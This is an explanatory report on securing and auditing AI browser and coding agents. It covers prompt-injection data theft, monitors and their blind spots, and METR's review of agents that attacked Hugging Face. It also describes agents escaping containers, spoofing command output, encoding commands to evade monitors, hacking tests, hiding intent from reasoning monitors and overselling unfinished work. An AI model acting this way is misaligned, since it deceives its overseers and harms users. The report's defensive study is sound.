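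|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
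| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Chrome's result is consistent with a first version that had no read-only list. However, the test asked Gemini for a summary, and the checks on auto browse may not apply to summaries.

The researchers then built a complete attack on Atlas in agent mode. The test page contained a frame from another origin and an instruction to include the frame's contents in the summary and enter the summary into a form. The user asked only for a summary. The agent read the frame and filled in the form, which was automatically submitted to the attacker.

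The attack also worked in the other direction, with a frame stealing from the page around it. This is more worrying because many sensitive sites don't allow other sites to embed them but do display advertisements in frames on their own pages.

Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them and didn't try to develop a sophisticated one. The study shows that little besides the model's resistance to injection would prevent the theft in these products. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage if that resistance failed, because it can run its own code inside any page or frame. It also read text in password fields that the screen showed as dots, as did Atlas in agent mode.

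Firefox had the most restrictive design. Its agent received the text of the outer page only after the user clicked "Summarize page", and the user could read the prompt that Firefox sent. That would have stopped the attack, but an agent with so little access couldn't book a hotel.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often data leaks in this way. In each run, the agent did a task on an imitation site with private details, such as a pharmacy, then moved to an imitation of a public site, such as Reddit, where an attacker had planted an instruction. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact details the attacker wanted. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked them in 99 of 150 runs. The researchers did not test Chrome.

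Leaks also happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the frame's private details every time. It never did so when visiting two clean pages one after the other.

Wang and colleagues added a guard to BrowserOS that labels everything the agent reads with the page's origin and copies those labels to whatever the agent writes from that material. Before the agent types into a page, the guard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it asks the user first. In the hotel search, it would ask before the agent copied the user's address from a shop's order history into a booking form.

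The guard reduced leaks in the benchmark to zero and added between 2.07 and 5.79 percent to the running time, with no statistically significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But the researchers treat a transfer that the user approves as authorized, so the protection depends on users reading the approval requests, which becomes less likely as approving becomes a habit. An agent that compares hotels on one site and emails the result from another would routinely move data between origins with the user's approval.

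### To read the page or not

Chrome's injection classifier has to read the attacker's text to detect an attack, and that text may be worded to mislead the classifier as well as the planner. Attackers can also try many wordings. Wang and colleagues used one model to rewrite an injected instruction and another to score the results, which raised the share of leaking runs from 42 to 84 percent for one agent and one pair of sites. They were attacking agents, but anyone who can query a classifier repeatedly could probably use the same method on it.

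The User Alignment Critic avoids this danger by not reading the page, but this leaves it with less information about each action. If the planner proposes a click on "Continue", the critic may be unable to determine whether the click opens the next page or pays for the room. Supplying the button's label and the text around it would help, but both come from the website, so each extra detail also gives an attacker another way to influence the critic.

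Parker answers that the critic has a simpler job than the planner because it only has to approve or reject each action. This argument holds for actions that are plainly unrelated to the task, such as opening the user's email during a hotel search. It is weaker when the right decision depends on the page, as when the agent proposes to reserve a room without noticing that the price is non-refundable.

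Anthropic made a similar choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. Its "auto mode" sends each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user for permission. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the tool results or anything else the agent has written. Leaving out the agent's messages presumably also prevents the agent from swaying the verdict with a persuasive explanation. A separate probe screens tool results for injections, so Anthropic, like Google, uses one check that reads untrusted text and another that doesn't.

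Unlike Google, Anthropic has published error rates for its classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites them as 0.4 percent of harmless actions blocked and 17 percent of harmful ones missed. Even the low rate of false alarms matters in a long run. If a browser check had the same rate for every action and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in forty harmless steps would be

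1 − 0.996^40 ≈ 15 percent

*Measuring the Permission Gate* also tested auto mode independently, on 128 requests that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier did not monitor the agent's edits to files. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure for ordinary use, because the requests were chosen to be difficult, but it shows that a check can't stop actions that never pass through it. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

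### Planning before reading

Chrome's planner reads web pages, so the checks around it have to treat any proposed action as possibly coming from an attacker. The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, removes that possibility by dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads a web page. A quarantined model reads the pages and answers questions about them, but can't use tools.

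CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this pattern by having the privileged model write the complete plan as a program before the agent opens any page. An interpreter then runs the program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the interpreter also tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call. For example, a rule could forbid sending private files to an email address that came from a web page.

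For the hotel search, the plan might be to search for hotels in York, turn on the parking filter, read each hotel's price and parking fee, and report the lowest total. The quarantined model would fill in the prices and fees. A malicious hotel review could make it return the wrong fee, but couldn't add a step that opens the user's email. A reviewer could therefore approve the possible actions before the run and then focus on the values that came from web pages.

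The separation protects the plan while the model writes it. Unless the software also protects the stored plan, someone with access to it could still edit it afterwards to insert a step, as in the plan injection attacks on Agent-E.

CaMeL performed well on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents call functions such as "send email". Agents completed fewer tasks there with CaMeL than without it, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop as "comparatively modest". Websites are harder, because the planner can't know in advance whether a cookie notice will appear or where a button will be.

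*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the system to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes branches for every situation it anticipates. At each branch, the quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. About half of a plan goes unused in any one run.

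The researchers tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Chrome and other desktop programs. They took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent and ran them with the two models separated.

| Attempts allowed | Of Claude's 109 tasks, solved with separation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (28%) |
| 3 | 57 (52%) |
| 5 | 62 (57%) |

The 57 percent in the abstract thus comes from five attempts, and it applies only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. For a user who wants one hotel booking, the first row is the relevant one. The loss is severe, although the comparison puts the separated system at a disadvantage because it leaves out any task that only that system could solve.

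On the full benchmark, the small open-source agent UI-TARS solved 24.4 percent of tasks by itself. With separation, it solved about 22 percent on one attempt and 29 percent within three. Some of the improvement probably came from giving the small agent a much stronger model as its planner. In these tests, the choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of agent, so newer planners may have reduced the loss.

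Separation used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that plans one step at a time used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

An attacker can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The quarantined model misidentified it as a real notice, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps that the plan already contains. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and checking with a second vision model was also unreliable.

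They left out CaMeL's rules about where data may go, because applying such a rule requires knowing what an action does, and "click at this position" could do anything. A browser agent that acts on named links and form fields might be able to use more of those rules than one that works only from screenshots.

### Harm that no single action reveals

Suppose a user sets a limit of £120 for a trip and the agent makes three payments of £50. A check that compares each payment with the limit would approve all three, because it doesn't track earlier payments. Ordinary software could fix this by keeping a running total. The origin labels that Wang and colleagues use are another simple form of memory, since they keep a fact about an earlier page available when the agent types.

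Checking a total or a label works only for a danger that the designer foresaw. OpenAI had a less predictable problem with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. In one case, the model got around a restriction through several steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded that safety checks must also assess the outcome that a series of actions is working towards.

OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or doing something the user has ruled out. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them better.

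In the replay test, the new safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI judged low in severity. The company then restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI published no detection rate for that test and no false-alarm rate. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a nuisance. If the replayed model had received the extra training, the test also couldn't separate the effect of that training from the monitor's. OpenAI tested the system on its own staff's work, so the results may not carry over to a consumer's browser agent, which reads many more pages written by strangers.

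Following a whole run can also be expensive. In the earlier example of forty steps with 10,000 new tokens each, a monitor that reread the entire run at every step would process

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 8.2 million tokens

If the monitor reread the run only after every tenth step, it would process 1 million, but the agent could take up to ten actions between checks. A developer could reduce this processing by giving the monitor a summary or reusing earlier calculations. But a summary might leave out the step that mattered, and a monitor that reads web pages in full can be misled by them.

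### Advice with no suspicious action

All these checks look for a harmful action, but an agent can harm its user through its answer alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a false statement on one website could enter an agent's chat history and turn up later in an answer about something else. For example, if a user visits a fake bank site and later asks the agent for the bank's phone number, the agent could give the fake site's number, even though nobody had injected an instruction. They found the conditions for this in Atlas, Chrome and Comet, but did not carry out an attack.

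A hotel could similarly post false reviews saying its rooms are quiet. The agent would open the booking site, read the reviews and recommend the hotel, as the user wanted. The recommendation might be wrong, but there would be no action for the critic to veto or the user to refuse.

In the table, "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from how a check works, where no source has measured the effect. Everything in the last column is inferred.

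| Check | What it receives | Delay | What it can miss | Biased advice (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin limits | The proposed site and the task | A relevance check for each new site (length not published) | Harm on a permitted site, or between two of them | Missed if the misleading page is on a permitted site |
| Injection classifier | The page content | Probably little, because it runs while the planner works (inferred) | New wordings, and forged memories or links that involve no malicious page (inferred) | May catch a planted instruction, but not a false review |
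| User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Probably one more model call per action (inferred) | Harmful actions that fit the task (inferred) | Missed, because reading hotel pages fits the task |
| User confirmation | What the request displays | Until the user answers | Actions that the software doesn't recognise as sensitive, and approvals given out of habit | Missed, because giving advice triggers no request |
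| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | The user's request for the plan, and page content for the values | 1.88 times the tokens in the computer-use version | False values that steer the agent into a harmful branch | Missed, because false reviews can still change the values |
| Origin labels | The source of the data and its destination | 2.07 to 5.79 percent more running time | Harm within one website (inferred), and transfers that the user wrongly approves | Missed, because the answer goes to the user and not to another site |
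| OpenAI's whole-run monitor | The whole run so far | Not published | Some low-severity actions in the replay test, with no rate published | Might be caught if the monitor compared the answer with the pages, but OpenAI designed it to find bypassed limits |

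## How can finished runs be reviewed when there are too many to read?

A biased recommendation can pass every check made before an action, so someone has to look for it among finished runs. The imagined service has a million runs a day, and reading them all at 20 hours each would take 20 million hours. The company therefore has to choose which runs people open and find out what that choice misses.

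Success is a poor guide to whether a run needs attention. *AgentSpy* (2026) examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every automatic test. Reviewers flagged 16 of them for activity unrelated to the task, including eight for network access that nobody had requested. These weren't browser agents, but a browser agent can likewise book a hotel successfully while also visiting unrelated sites.

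Reviewers can't rely on the agent's closing summary either. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents after they finish, gives the example of a summary that describes a product meeting every condition, although the agent never applied the right filters and missed another product that qualified. A link to the page may not help, because the filters and sort order can be gone when the user opens it.

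### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't distinguish the two, because the fraud is visible only across many interactions. Such classifiers also tend to detect only the harms their developers trained them to detect.

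Anthropic's method starts with a model that summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's output. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred. Each summary follows a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

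The model then receives hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms and cites individual interactions as examples. The model also assigns one of several levels of harm, which Anthropic's instructions define with examples. The level helps determine which reports a person reads.

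A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team first reads the report. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the original prompts it cites to check that the evidence is real. They also read a random sample of prompts, which helps show whether the evidence is typical, since a user with five suspicious interactions out of 500 could otherwise appear to use the system mostly for fraud.

The model can also flag harms that its instructions don't explicitly list, and in one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse Anthropic had found by then was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

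To test the first stage, members of the team compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a model from October 2024, with the original interactions, some from internal attack tests and some from real use. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy, meaning that it invented nothing, and for completeness, meaning that it covered everything important. "Mostly" allowed minor deficiencies, and the team counted it as good enough to judge whether the interaction was harmful. They rated 96 percent of the summaries "Yes" or "Mostly" for accuracy and 98 percent for completeness.

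These are good results, but Sumers and colleagues don't say how many summaries they are based on or give separate scores for harmful interactions. If one interaction in 100 was harmful, a summarizer could omit the harm every time and still score 99 percent for completeness. Such an extreme failure is unlikely because the evaluation included attack tests.

The second stage is harder to assess. The team checked the harm levels against human judgements, measuring precision (the share of flagged cases that were really harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flagged), but published neither figure. Measured recall also depends on which cases people have judged. If reviewers open an account only when its report looks suspicious, the calculation misses any harm that the summaries left out.

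Anthropic built the system to catch users who misuse Claude, but an audit of a browser agent also has to find users harmed by a website or by the agent itself. The same steps could do this with different instructions, but someone would have to measure their accuracy again. Sumers and colleagues planned to develop automatic measures of summary quality and to extend the method to advanced cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the originals, and uses a separate system, Clio, to find patterns across many users.

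*Hodoscope* (2026) uses summaries to find misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. It summarizes each action, leaving out details specific to the task, and groups actions with a similar purpose. For example, searches for a function in two different programs go in the same group. The summaries affect only the grouping, and the reviewer can still open each action's original record.

### What a thousandfold compression leaves out

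Suppose an interaction contains 300,000 tokens and its summary 300. The summary is one thousandth as long. If a user has 500 such interactions, the model can read all the summaries together:

500 × 300 = 150,000 tokens

A person would need about 7,500 hours to read the 150 million tokens of originals, seven and a half hours to read the summaries, and a few minutes to read the final report.

Suppose one of the originals contains a hotel review with a 30-token instruction for AI agents. The instruction is one ten-thousandth of the text, so it will reach the summary only if the summarizer identifies it as important. If the agent ignored the instruction, the summary will probably describe an ordinary hotel search. That doesn't harm this user, but a company that wanted to warn others about the page would not learn about the instruction from the summary.

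If the agent obeyed the attacker's instruction by making a purchase or sending an email, that action would probably appear in the summary, because Anthropic's summaries include effects in the real world. The instruction that caused it might not appear. A summary that says "the user searched for hotels and emailed a list of contacts" makes the attacker's goal look like the user's intent. If the instruction was to recommend Hotel C, even the agent's action looks normal, and a 300-token summary about hotels in York would give a reviewer no reason to open the original.

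An instruction on a web page could also tell the summarizer to leave something out. A company could require every summary to quote any page text that addresses an AI system, but the summarizer might not recognise a disguised instruction.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors individual runs instead of summarizing each user's activity. In March 2026 it reported monitoring 99.9 percent of the traffic from the coding agents its staff use. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and received everything the agent had read and done, along with its chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

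Across tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It found agents that disguised commands with a simple encoding to get past monitoring, and others that tried to upload files to the public internet. After receiving hundreds of requests for the time, one agent began replying with instructions to delete the login keys on the user's computer, which OpenAI attributed to extreme confusion. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming.

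False alarms of this severity can't outnumber the alerts. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false and there were only 10 million runs, the false-alarm rate would be 0.01 percent. This rate doesn't measure how many bad runs the monitor missed, since a monitor that never raised an alert would have a false-alarm rate of zero.

OpenAI also compared the monitor with reports from its employees, and found that it had flagged everything they reported and more. If those reports were a random sample of all the bad runs, this would be useful evidence. Had employees reported 20 runs, for example, and the monitor caught all 20, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than about 14 percent of bad runs, because

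0.86^20 ≈ 5 percent

But employees report only what they notice. They will complain if an agent deletes a colleague's files, but may not if it skips a security check. The monitor is also more likely to detect the obvious cases, so its results can match the employees' reports perfectly while it misses most of the subtle ones.

### Ten million runs and 100 bad ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose ten million runs include 100 bad ones, and a monitor detects 95 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It raises

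100 × 0.95 = 95 true alerts

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Only 95 of about 10,095 alerts (0.94 percent) are real. At ten minutes each, people would need almost 1,700 hours to review them all. After a hundred false alerts in a row, a reviewer may also start closing them without much thought, as people do with permission requests.

When a problem is common, by contrast, most alerts are real. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8 percent of 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. At that rate, ten million runs would include 180,000 bad ones. The same monitor would raise 171,000 true alerts and about 9,800 false ones, so 95 percent would be real. Reviewers could not read them all, so they would do better to read a sample and fix the cause.

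For rare problems, a company can send the flagged runs to a second monitor and show people only those that both flag. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 90 bad runs and 10 harmless ones remain. However, two language models often flag the same things. If the second monitor also flags half of the harmless runs that the first flagged, people receive 5,000 false alerts instead of 10.

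A second monitor that reads only flagged runs can't catch the five bad runs that the first one missed. To catch them, it has to read every run and raise its own alerts, which roughly doubles the number of false alerts. It may still miss the same five, for example if neither monitor detects an instruction hidden in an image.

| How the monitors work | Bad runs found, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
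|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Both must flag, half of the false alarms shared | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | Almost 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Either may flag, same five runs missed | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Using the same model as agent and monitor makes shared errors more likely. The monitor may accept the agent's mistaken reasoning, and a deceptive model might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI uses several monitors on each run, including older models, which should help. But models from one company share much of their training, so a simple rule or a person is likely to make more independent mistakes. For example, ordinary code can check whether the agent wrote to an address outside the task, and persuasive text on the page can't affect the result.

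### Random audits and planted cases

To find out what a monitor misses, someone has to look at runs it didn't flag. The simplest way is to read a random sample of them. If a reviewer reads n runs and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of bad runs is below about 3/n. Reading 3,000 runs without finding a bad one puts the rate below about 0.1 percent, but takes 500 hours at ten minutes per run.

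However, 0.1 percent of ten million runs is 10,000 bad runs. In the example, the monitor missed only five bad runs, and a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.15 percent chance of including any of them.

Reviewers can improve their odds of finding a missed run by sampling more heavily where mistakes are expensive. Suppose four of the five missed runs are among the 100,000 in which the agent made a payment. A random sample of 3,000 from that group would have about a 12 percent chance of including at least one of the four. It would rarely include a run in which the agent only gave biased advice, so reviewers should still sample some of the other runs.

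Ten minutes is also probably too little for a run that takes 20 hours to read in full. In that time, a reviewer would check the request, the actions, the notes and perhaps a few pages, and could easily overlook the one review that mattered, so a clean audit would mean only that quick checks found nothing.

Testers can measure detection directly by planting cases, because they know the right answer. For a browser agent, a tester could copy a booking site, add a review that tells AI agents to recommend Hotel C, and let the agent search the copy. If the agent follows the instruction, the tester puts the recorded run in the same queue as real ones, without a label. If nobody reports the run, the tester can check each stage to see whether the summary left out the instruction, the model rated the harm too low, or a person closed the alert.

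If reviewers catch 190 of 200 planted runs, the detection rate for runs of that kind is probably between 91 and 97 percent. The rate may be much lower for other kinds, since testers can plant only the attacks they have thought of. Attackers will also adapt to whatever the monitor catches. It helps to have one group write the planted cases and another build the monitor, and to add every real failure the monitor missed to the planted cases.

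### Searching transcripts with a written question

A monitor looks for problems that its developers chose in advance, but an auditor often starts with a new question, such as how many agents recommended a hotel without checking the parking fee. Several tools use language models to answer such questions across thousands of transcripts. The research organisation Transluce introduced one of them, Docent, in March 2025. Meridian Labs built another, Inspect Scout, with UK AISI, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Some questions are simpler, such as whether a run's log contains a forbidden web address. PaperBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research, checks for these addresses and marks the runs that contain them for review.

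Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, which produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They used Docent to examine some of the transcripts, including those of a Browser-use agent on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. They gave Docent a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a run shows a certain behaviour. They refined the rubric until it read like a decision tree, and GPT-5 then applied it to each transcript.

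The searches revealed behaviour that the scores didn't show. In eight cases, an agent found the answer to its task in the benchmark's published data or in a research paper, though some agents noticed this and didn't use the answer. An agent that needed ten years of snowfall records found only some of the years and presented the result as complete. Another couldn't open a review site and gave a figure from its own knowledge. A third found the closest bar and, without checking any source, said it had wheelchair access.

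One rubric flagged runs in which the agent claimed success without having retrieved all the evidence for its answer. On AssistantBench, it flagged 67 percent of the failed runs and 45 percent of the successful ones, so those successful answers may have lacked full support from the pages the agent had read. A hotel recommendation can also be right without that support, by luck or from something the model learned in training, and the user cannot tell when this has happened.

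Docent's rubric for obstacles such as browser crashes applied only to runs without a final answer, which could hardly have succeeded. Docent found such obstacles in 56 percent of failed runs and 2 percent of successful ones, but the rubric's restriction makes this difference less impressive than it looks. An auditor reading such a comparison needs the wording of the rubric as well as the percentages.

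The researchers checked 49 of the flags for unsupported answers by hand and found a precision of 0.87, so about six were wrong. They didn't measure how many unsupported answers Docent missed, because finding those would have meant reading long transcripts that it had passed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 apply one of the AssistantBench rubrics and compared its decisions with GPT-5's. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa,

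κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of runs on which the two models agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the result was 0.82. This shows that the rubric was clear enough for two models to apply it consistently. It can't show that they were right, since both may have overlooked the same things.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends having people label transcripts that were not used to develop the rubric, then comparing their labels with the model's. Which errors matter most depends on the purpose. If an auditor is looking for rare and serious events, such as an agent emptying a user's bank account, the search should miss as few as possible, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. If the auditor is estimating how common something is, missed cases and false alarms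 both distort the estimate.

One objection is that the reviewing model is also unreliable, so someone would have to check its work too. The paper argues that reading a transcript for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is persuasive for a question such as whether the agent opened Hotel B's page, but less so for whether the agent gave biased advice, because the reviewing model would need to know what good advice would have been.

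Transcripts can also show that the agent wasn't at fault. The same paper examined a simulated airline's customer service desk, where 13 agents had tried each task five times. On average, they succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8 percent of the tasks. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities, and without those tasks the average rose to 40.0 percent. A company that sees many failed bookings might similarly find that one hotel's website is broken.

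These tools still depend on complete logs. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that marks where an agent compacted its history or handed work to another agent, and leaves a person to judge how well the agent performed. If the company has deleted the original transcripts, the tool can still display its stored analysis, but not the excerpts a reviewer would need to check it.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

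In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. Although they weren't browser agents, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how to read logs on this scale. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

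They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take a person 65,000 hours to read.

The investigators first had to check whether their transcripts covered the relevant activity. OpenAI had given them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, METR chose random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. For 15 messages about the attack, it found only three of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by the simpler criterion of whether the agent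 had used the message board.

METR repeated the test on the enlarged set with 100 random messages. It found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases, only the likely author in six, and no author in one. The test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. An auditor of browser agents could similarly pick random bookings from a hotel's records and look for the run that made each one.

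METR had transcripts from nearly all the agents, but the record of what they did was incomplete. The agents' containers, the closed environments in which they ran, sometimes reset and wiped recent history, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimated that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent looked up the time. METR checked these estimates against the exact times of 20 actions, which OpenAI retrieved.

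METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators also read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts themselves. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

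Even so, the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators didn't have time to go through much of what several of the searches had found.

An early search for deception missed one of the most important findings, which was that some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. They could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, the agent seems to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR discovered this only after further analysis. It then searched for this behavior specifically and found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, but still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

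All the altered records METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR can't rule out better disguised ones. This is a serious problem for reviewers because most methods of reading logs assume the log is true. A hash chain would only have protected the false output. To detect the false output, an investigator would need a record the agent couldn't alter, such as a list of the programs the host computer had actually run.

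METR also had reason to doubt its AI analysts. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used for analysis, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, making up about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them. They also say nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

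OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. METR found failed attempts to delete messages and considers it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but it had no earlier copy to compare.

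## How far can the agent's own words be trusted as evidence?

METR's AI analysts tended to accept an agent's description of its own work, and human reviewers can make the same mistake. Its seriousness depends on the kind of text they are reading. An agent rereads a stored plan and acts on it, writes reasoning before an action, and writes a report after finishing the work. For each text, a reviewer can ask whether it influenced the agent's behaviour, whether it is complete and whether it is true.

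Whether a text is true, whether it is complete and whether it influenced the agent's actions are separate questions. The final message in the hotel search was true, but it left out the unchecked Hotel B, and it had no influence on the search because the search was already over.

### A plan can be influential and false

The best evidence that an agent's plan influences its actions comes from attacks that alter the plan. Patlan and colleagues changed only Agent-E's stored plan, and the agent often carried out the inserted step, so the plan must have influenced it. A match between plan and actions is weaker evidence, because the model could have chosen its actions for other reasons and then updated the plan to fit.

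But many of these attacks failed, so the plan was one influence among several. Plans also contain little detail. An entry such as "Compare: under way" doesn't show why the agent opened Hotel A's page before Hotel B's.

Plan entries can also be wrong, like the premature "Compare: done" in the hotel search. An agent that reads this entry at its next step has no reason to go back, so a false entry can end a search early. The plan is therefore good evidence of what the agent was likely to do next, but much weaker evidence of what it had done. The same applies to the notes that an agent such as Browser-use rereads at every step.

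### Reasoning that exposed cheating

Reasoning can influence an action because the model writes it first and then chooses its next words with that text in its context. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early attempt to use this. GPT-4o monitored the reasoning, actions and outputs of a reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. The model in training was supposed to fix code so that a set of tests would pass, but it sometimes disabled the tests instead. Its reasoning often made the intention plain, with remarks such as "Let's hack". GPT-4o caught far more of this cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw the actions alone.

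OpenAI then tried to train the cheating away by lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less but didn't stop, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. The monitor saw only the reasoning in this second experiment, so a monitor that also saw the code changes might have done better. OpenAI advised other companies not to put strong training pressure on their models' reasoning.

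Given the experiment's result, innocent-looking reasoning may mean that the model had no bad intention, or that it learned in training to leave such an intention out.

### How OpenAI measures what a monitor can learn

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI considers this too strict a requirement for safety monitoring, and hard or impossible to measure. It instead measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour from the text it receives. The result depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is faithful.

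*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues (December 2025), introduced a set of tests of how far an agent's own words can be trusted as evidence. The set has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and uses three basic designs. In intervention tests, the researchers change something the agent receives, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and a monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find evidence that the agent used one of them. Outcome tests concern facts that the researchers can establish independently. For example, an agent that passes the tests in an impossible programming task must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

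The basic score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

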